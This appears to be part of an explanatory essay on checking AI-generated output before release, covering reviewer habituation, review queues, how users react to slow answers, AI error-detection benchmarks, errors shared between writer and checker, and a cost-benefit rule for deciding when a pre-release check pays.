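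total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the effect of using the AI for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between a regular user and a first-time user. Suppose 90% of doctors' replies to patients are free of errors without AI, 94% when doctors first review AI drafts, and 88% after six months of reviewing them. The immediate effect is +4 percentage points, the habituation effect is −6, and the total effect is −2. A one-day trial would show only the four-point gain.

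Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by randomly assigning reviewers to different schedules. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. Testing reviewers after they lose it shows whether their unaided skill has changed. Many trials instead randomize case by case, so the same reviewer sees the AI's answer for some cases but not others. This can bias the results, because reviewers may carry habits from the cases with AI into those without it.

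A trial of this kind could settle much of the question for written claims if researchers also planted errors in the AI's drafts. To find out whether rare errors are harder to catch, they should vary the rate, for example by planting errors in one draft in five for some reviewers and one in 100 for others. They could give half the reviewers in each group links to the sources and tell half of them the AI's error rate. At one error in 100, a reviewer who reads 50 drafts a day would meet only about ten errors in a month, so the trial would need hundreds of reviewers or many months. Researchers would also have to record how many correct drafts the reviewers changed or rejected.

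## What checking and waiting cost at scale

An organisation that reviews every AI draft pays its reviewers to read the correct ones too. If 5% of drafts contain an error, reviewers read 19 correct drafts for every one with an error. When the AI writes twice as many drafts, the cost of reviewing them doubles, while the cost of writing them may hardly change.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this difference. In their model, the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and available knowledge grow, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of checking the result follows a different formula:

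cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges / expert's experience

A compiler rejects faulty code within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to see whether a company succeeds. An expert can often foresee a bad outcome, which lowers the cost of checking, but experts also charge more. If someone with twice the experience charges three times the wage, the check costs 50% more. A firm will automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person, even if nobody can afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of such tasks to grow.

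Part of this argument is true by definition. When software takes over a check, such as running a test on new code, that check counts as production in the model, so verification includes only the slow human part. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can verify some results with little effort, including mathematical proofs. They also suggest that chatbots became popular early because people can verify a chat answer in seconds. That is plausible for a picture or a short piece of code, but a saver can take a second to read that the ISA allowance is £25,000 and not know that it is wrong.

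Surveys of scientists give the argument some support. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They mostly put that time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well.

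But testing a hypothesis can take a laboratory, equipment or patients, so a longer backlog doesn't necessarily mean that scientists lack time to read AI output. About a third of the researchers reported neither a growing nor a shrinking backlog. The survey shows that the bottleneck has moved for many scientists, but a shortage of people to check claims explains only part of that shift.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all work for OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. The academics asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about one request in three, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This pattern suggests that people already ration their checking, although the data can't show how often they checked an answer outside ChatGPT, such as in a textbook.

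Academic conferences show the strain on reviewers more directly. Three leading AI conferences received 32,628 submissions in 2024 and 45,354 in 2025, according to Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. The total for 2026 will be about 73,900, including an estimate for one conference. The researchers can't prove that AI caused the increase. They also cite an analysis by the company Pangram, which found that AI had written 21% of the reviews for one of these conferences, ICLR 2026, against its rules.

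### How a queue turns volume into delay

Extra work lengthens the wait long before it exceeds what reviewers can handle. Consider one reviewer who clears ten items an hour on average and takes them in order. Items arrive at random, and the time each one needs also varies at random. A standard formula gives the average time in hours from an item's arrival to its release:

average time = 1 / (10 − arrivals per hour)

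| Arrivals per hour | Average time to release | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 10 or more | No limit | No limit |

A review takes six minutes on average, so at 9.5 arrivals an hour, an item spends 114 of its 120 minutes waiting. The reviewer is idle for only three minutes in the average hour. That may look efficient to a manager, but it leaves little slack to absorb a busy spell. At ten or more arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing as long as work arrives at that rate.

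Two reviewers get through items sooner if they share a queue. If 19 items an hour arrive for the pair, sharing cuts the average time from arrival to finished review from two hours to about one, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has items waiting. Working faster helps even more. When 9.5 items an hour arrive for a single reviewer, speeding up from ten items an hour to 11 takes only 33 seconds off each review but cuts the average time from two hours to 40 minutes. This makes rushing very tempting, but people reject fewer of an AI's errors when they have less time.

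Real queues can be longer than the formula predicts, because work often arrives in bursts. A newsroom needs most of its checks when a big story breaks, which is also when its readers least want to wait.

### How people react to a slow answer

Chatbot users watch the screen while they wait for an answer, whereas newspaper readers don't see a story waiting for an editor. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied how people react to the way an answer arrives, using records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

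From March 2026, the site saved money by storing answers. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to show a stored answer or have the model write a new one. Visitors watched a new answer appear as the model wrote it, which typically took 4.3 seconds. The site was supposed to imitate this with the stored answers, but a software fault made them fill the screen in about 0.3 seconds.

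Chen and colleagues compared votes on 265 texts that were each shown both streaming and all at once. Excluding ties, a text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also seven percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared at once, so their votes are a poor guide to accuracy. They may have taken the instant answer for a stock reply, or found streaming text easier to follow.

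Chen and colleagues measured the effect of waiting in 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed. Some answers arrived slowly because a model's provider was busy that day. Slower answers did not win detectably more or fewer votes, but each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Most of this drop came from the longest waits. The chance hardly varied among the fastest 80% of conversations, but in the slowest 10%, where visitors typically waited 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest 10%.

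People using ChatGPT for everyday tasks were less patient. In 4.4 million replies from another dataset, most of the drop in follow-up messages occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the second-fastest tenth. The harm from losing a follow-up is hard to measure, because a user may leave in frustration or because the answer was all they needed. If the answer was wrong, a follow-up might have exposed the error.

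These results suggest that a developer who holds back an answer for checking should stream it after approval, even though the full text is ready. They also suggest that a check lasting a few seconds would drive away few users. But Chen and colleagues did not test answers held back for checking. Their stored answers appeared all at once after almost no wait, and their slow answers streamed, so no participant waited 20 seconds at a blank screen and then received a whole checked answer.

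In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, published in April 2026, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 Americans do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. Their server held each answer back for 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then streamed it at a fixed speed, as a developer might do after a check. People who waited two seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.1 for those who waited nine or 20. The two-second group also rated the answers less useful than the nine-second group did. Trust did not differ clearly, and people sent about as many prompts whatever the wait.

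Differences between the two experiments may explain why Tan and colleagues found no change in the number of prompts, despite the French results. Tan and colleagues paid people to finish three tasks, which gave participants a reason to stay, whereas visitors to compar:IA could leave. They also delayed only the first word of the answer, while a busy provider on compar:IA could slow the whole answer.

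The 16-second wait in the earlier example of a full-output check is within the range that Tan and colleagues tested, and it might improve the reader's opinion of the answer. But an equally slow answer that nobody has checked would get the same credit. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Tan and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding pauses that make a system look more careful than it is. A message such as "checking the sources" during the wait is fair only if the software is checking them.

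Neither study covers the wait for a human reviewer. A two-hour wait would be about 65 times as long as the typical wait in the slowest tenth of the French conversations, and most people would close the page before it ended. A company that wants human reviewers to check private answers would have to send those answers later.

### How well AI finds errors

If human reviewers are too slow, AI can check the output instead, but it may miss most errors. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper for an ICLR 2026 workshop, states in its abstract that "current AI" catches only 21% of errors in scientific manuscripts.

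That figure was already old. It matches the best result in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025), which tested whether ten models could find 91 author-acknowledged errors in 83 published papers. OpenAI's o3 did best, catching 21.1% of the errors. But only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the 91, so a person would have had to read about 16 reports to find each known error. Results also varied widely by type of error. With four attempts, o3 found 63% of the mistakes in equations and proofs, but none of the duplicated images.

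By June 2026 the results were much better. Jayaram and colleagues at Google tested the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 equation and proof errors from the same collection. With a single request, the model caught 16 of them, or 55.2%. The Paper Assistant Tool, which Google built around the model, caught 26, or 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into parts and uses more computing time on the difficult ones. Separate AI agents examine each part, and another combines their reports and searches the web to remove invented references.

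AI checking has clearly improved, but the 21% and 90% figures come from different tests. Jayaram and colleagues used only mathematics and computer science papers, left out the images that o3 had failed on, and graded the answers less strictly. They caution that their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Checking also produces false alarms, and Jayaram and colleagues explain why running a model many times produces so many. If each run reports ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, ten runs produce about 100 reports for a person to sort through, with perhaps one critical error among them. Their tool should produce fewer false alarms, but they don't give its rate. When researchers tried it on their own papers before submitting them to two conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.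 Someone who asks a chatbot about tax can't dismiss a mistaken criticism of the answer as quickly as an author can dismiss one of their own proof.

The share of errors an AI checker catches also depends heavily on the model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested 12 reviewing systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. A company that wants to rely on AI checking therefore has to test its own checker on the kind of claim it publishes.

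*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well AI systems spot invented citations, shows how a high catch rate can mislead. In one round, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the fakes and its Opus 4.7 caught 90.6%. But the researchers later discovered that 27 papers they had labelled as invented were real. Sonnet had flagged 19 of them as fake and Opus eight. These papers were probably unusually obscure, so the models would make fewer such mistakes on ordinary ones. Still, part of Sonnet's small lead came from wrongly flagging real papers as fake.

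Even an imperfect checker can save people a lot of work. Suppose an AI checker catches 90% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, it flags 45 wrong ones and 95 correct ones. A person who reviews ten an hour can review these 140 in 14 hours instead of spending 100 hours on all 1,000, but the five errors the checker missed reach readers unreviewed. About a third of the outputs the person reads contain an error, instead of one in 20, which may help them stay alert. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) analyses this arrangement, in which people use an unreliable screen that takes few resources to choose where to apply a limited number of accurate checks.

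### Errors that writer and checker share

The calculation assumes that the checker is equally good at catching all of the writer's errors. But two models trained on similar text may make the same factual error. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, AI checking can make output look safer than it is. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that they call AI checking a "tempting shortcut".

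If the writer and the checker share half of those 50 errors, the checker passes all 25 shared errors and catches 90% of the others, or about 22. Its catch rate is 45%, even though it may have scored 90% on errors made by another system. Adding a third model with the same false beliefs won't help. A test with planted errors won't reveal the problem either, unless the planted errors resemble the ones the writer makes.

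Some errors in a model's writing don't reflect a false belief, though. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, where it tended to exaggerate what related papers had established. Zyskind then had the model check the cited papers separately and built a fixed answer from those checks and its original judgement, which raised the share of clear statements to 95%.

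A model can sometimes catch its own mistakes if it checks its work as a separate task with access to the source. Zyskind's method works because the cited papers contain the evidence. SKEPTHICAL, one of the systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, follows the same principle by retrieving cited papers, running code to check numbers and using algebra software to check equations. A checker with access to evidence that the writer didn't use is less likely to repeat the writer's mistake than a second model working from memory.

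### Choosing what to check

Neither people nor AI can remove the need to choose what to check. Catalini and colleagues consider sampling inevitable once output grows faster than the supply of experts. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes automated checks for all results, human review of a random sample and of anything flagged, and full human review of high-stakes claims.

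When checking is based on stakes, reviewers check the outputs where an error would do the most damage, such as every answer about a drug dose. These outputs are easy to identify in advance among a hospital's discharge letters, but harder to identify in a general chatbot, where a question about grapefruit may come from someone taking heart medication.

Checking by uncertainty means reviewing the outputs the AI is least confident in, or those on which several attempts disagree. This method can miss confident mistakes, which are also the ones a second model is most likely to share.

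Checking a random sample catches few errors, but it is the only one of these methods that measures how many errors the others miss. Suppose a company has experts examine 500 outputs that passed all its other checks. If they find 25 errors and miss none, the error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. But if the true rate is 5% and the experts catch only 60% of errors, they will find about 15 and report a rate of 3%. The best reviewers should therefore check the sample, with plenty of time for each item.

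*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* also suggests lighter oversight for AI agents with a long record of good results in a field. That saves work, but a new version of a model may have the same name but make different mistakes. In *HALLMARK*, Opus 4.7 narrowly beat Sonnet 4.6 overall in May 2026 and narrowly lost to it in September. A company that relies on a past record should at least go back to checking more heavily after every update, until a new random sample confirms the record still holds.

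### A rule for checking first

The costs and benefits of a pre-release check fit into one comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the catch rate, *h* the harm to each reader whom an error misleads, and *N* the number of readers. Let *L* be the share of that harm that would remain if the organisation released the error and corrected it later. Finally, let *c* be the cost of the check and *d* the cost of the delay to each reader. Checking first pays when

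p × q × h × N × L > c + d × N

The left side is the harm that the check prevents on average, excluding any harm that a later correction would have repaired.

The following numbers are illustrative. Say that 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, a check costs $10, and the delay costs each reader one cent. For *L*, suppose that a correction reaches 37% of readers, the rough estimate for posts that got a Community Note on X, and undoes 60% of the harm to those it reaches. Then *L* is 1 − 0.37 × 0.6, or about 0.78. The product of *p*, *q* and *L* is 0.0234, so checking first pays if the harm per misled reader exceeds these amounts:

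| Readers | Calculation | Harm per reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.01 / 0.0234 | about $428 |
| 100 | $11 / 2.34 | about $4.70 |
| 1,000 | $20 / 23.4 | about $0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,010 / 23,400 | about $0.43 |

The check costs the same $10 however many people read the output, so human review makes much more sense for a news alert than for a private answer. For a private answer, the harm from a wrong drug dose would easily exceed the $428 threshold, but the harm from a wrong opening time would not. If no correction could reach the reader, *L* would be 1, but the threshold would fall only to about $334.

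Cheaper checks change the result far more. A software check that costs one cent and catches the same 60% would lower the threshold for a single reader from $428 to $0.85. Among the 140 outputs that the AI checker flagged in the earlier example, about 32% were wrong. Sending only those 140 to a human reviewer would also lower the threshold for a private answer, to about $67, not counting the cost of the AI screening.

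One cent is a low estimate of the cost of delay. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour loses a cent's worth in less than two seconds of waiting. The estimate suits readers who don't know that an output is on its way. If a chatbot's user had to wait half an hour for a reviewer, the delay would cost $10, and the threshold for a single reader would double to about $855.

The rule also treats the cost of delay as fixed, although each item sent for review slows down the others. When eight items an hour reach the reviewer who can clear ten, one more item adds about two hours of waiting in total for the other items. When 9.5 arrive an hour, it adds about 38 hours. A check that looks worthwhile by itself may not be when the reviewer is close to capacity.

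### Costs the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose the reviewer also blocks 5% of correct outputs, and each blocked output costs each reader 50 cents. That adds 0.95 × 0.05 × $0.50, or about 2.4 cents per reader, which is more than the assumed cost of the delay. With 1,000 readers, the threshold rises from $0.85 to $1.87. If the reviewer can correct an output instead of blocking it, most of this cost disappears.

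Some harm can't sensibly be priced in money. Under the rule, an error that costs a million people a dollar each would count the same as one that costs a single person a million dollars, but no later payment can restore a person's sight or the years they spent in prison. For such harm, an organisation should set the highest risk it will accept and check until it meets that limit, even where immediate release would be better on average. If it can't meet the limit, it shouldn't release the output.

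The organisation that pays for the check also rarely suffers the harm. If a company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits or lost customers, its threshold for 1,000 readers is $8.55 instead of $0.85. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to spend most on checking where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare and finance, and too little where many people each lose a little. A false claim that costs each of a million readers a dollar is well worth checking under the rule, but few of them would sue over a dollar. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms count more of the harm when they decide whether to check.

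Finally, the catch rate may fall over time. Reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking carefully, and those who always work with AI may lose some of their skill. Catalini and colleagues add that experts learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates junior jobs may later run short of people who can check AI output. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the threshold for 1,000 readers doubles to $1.71, while each check still costs $10.
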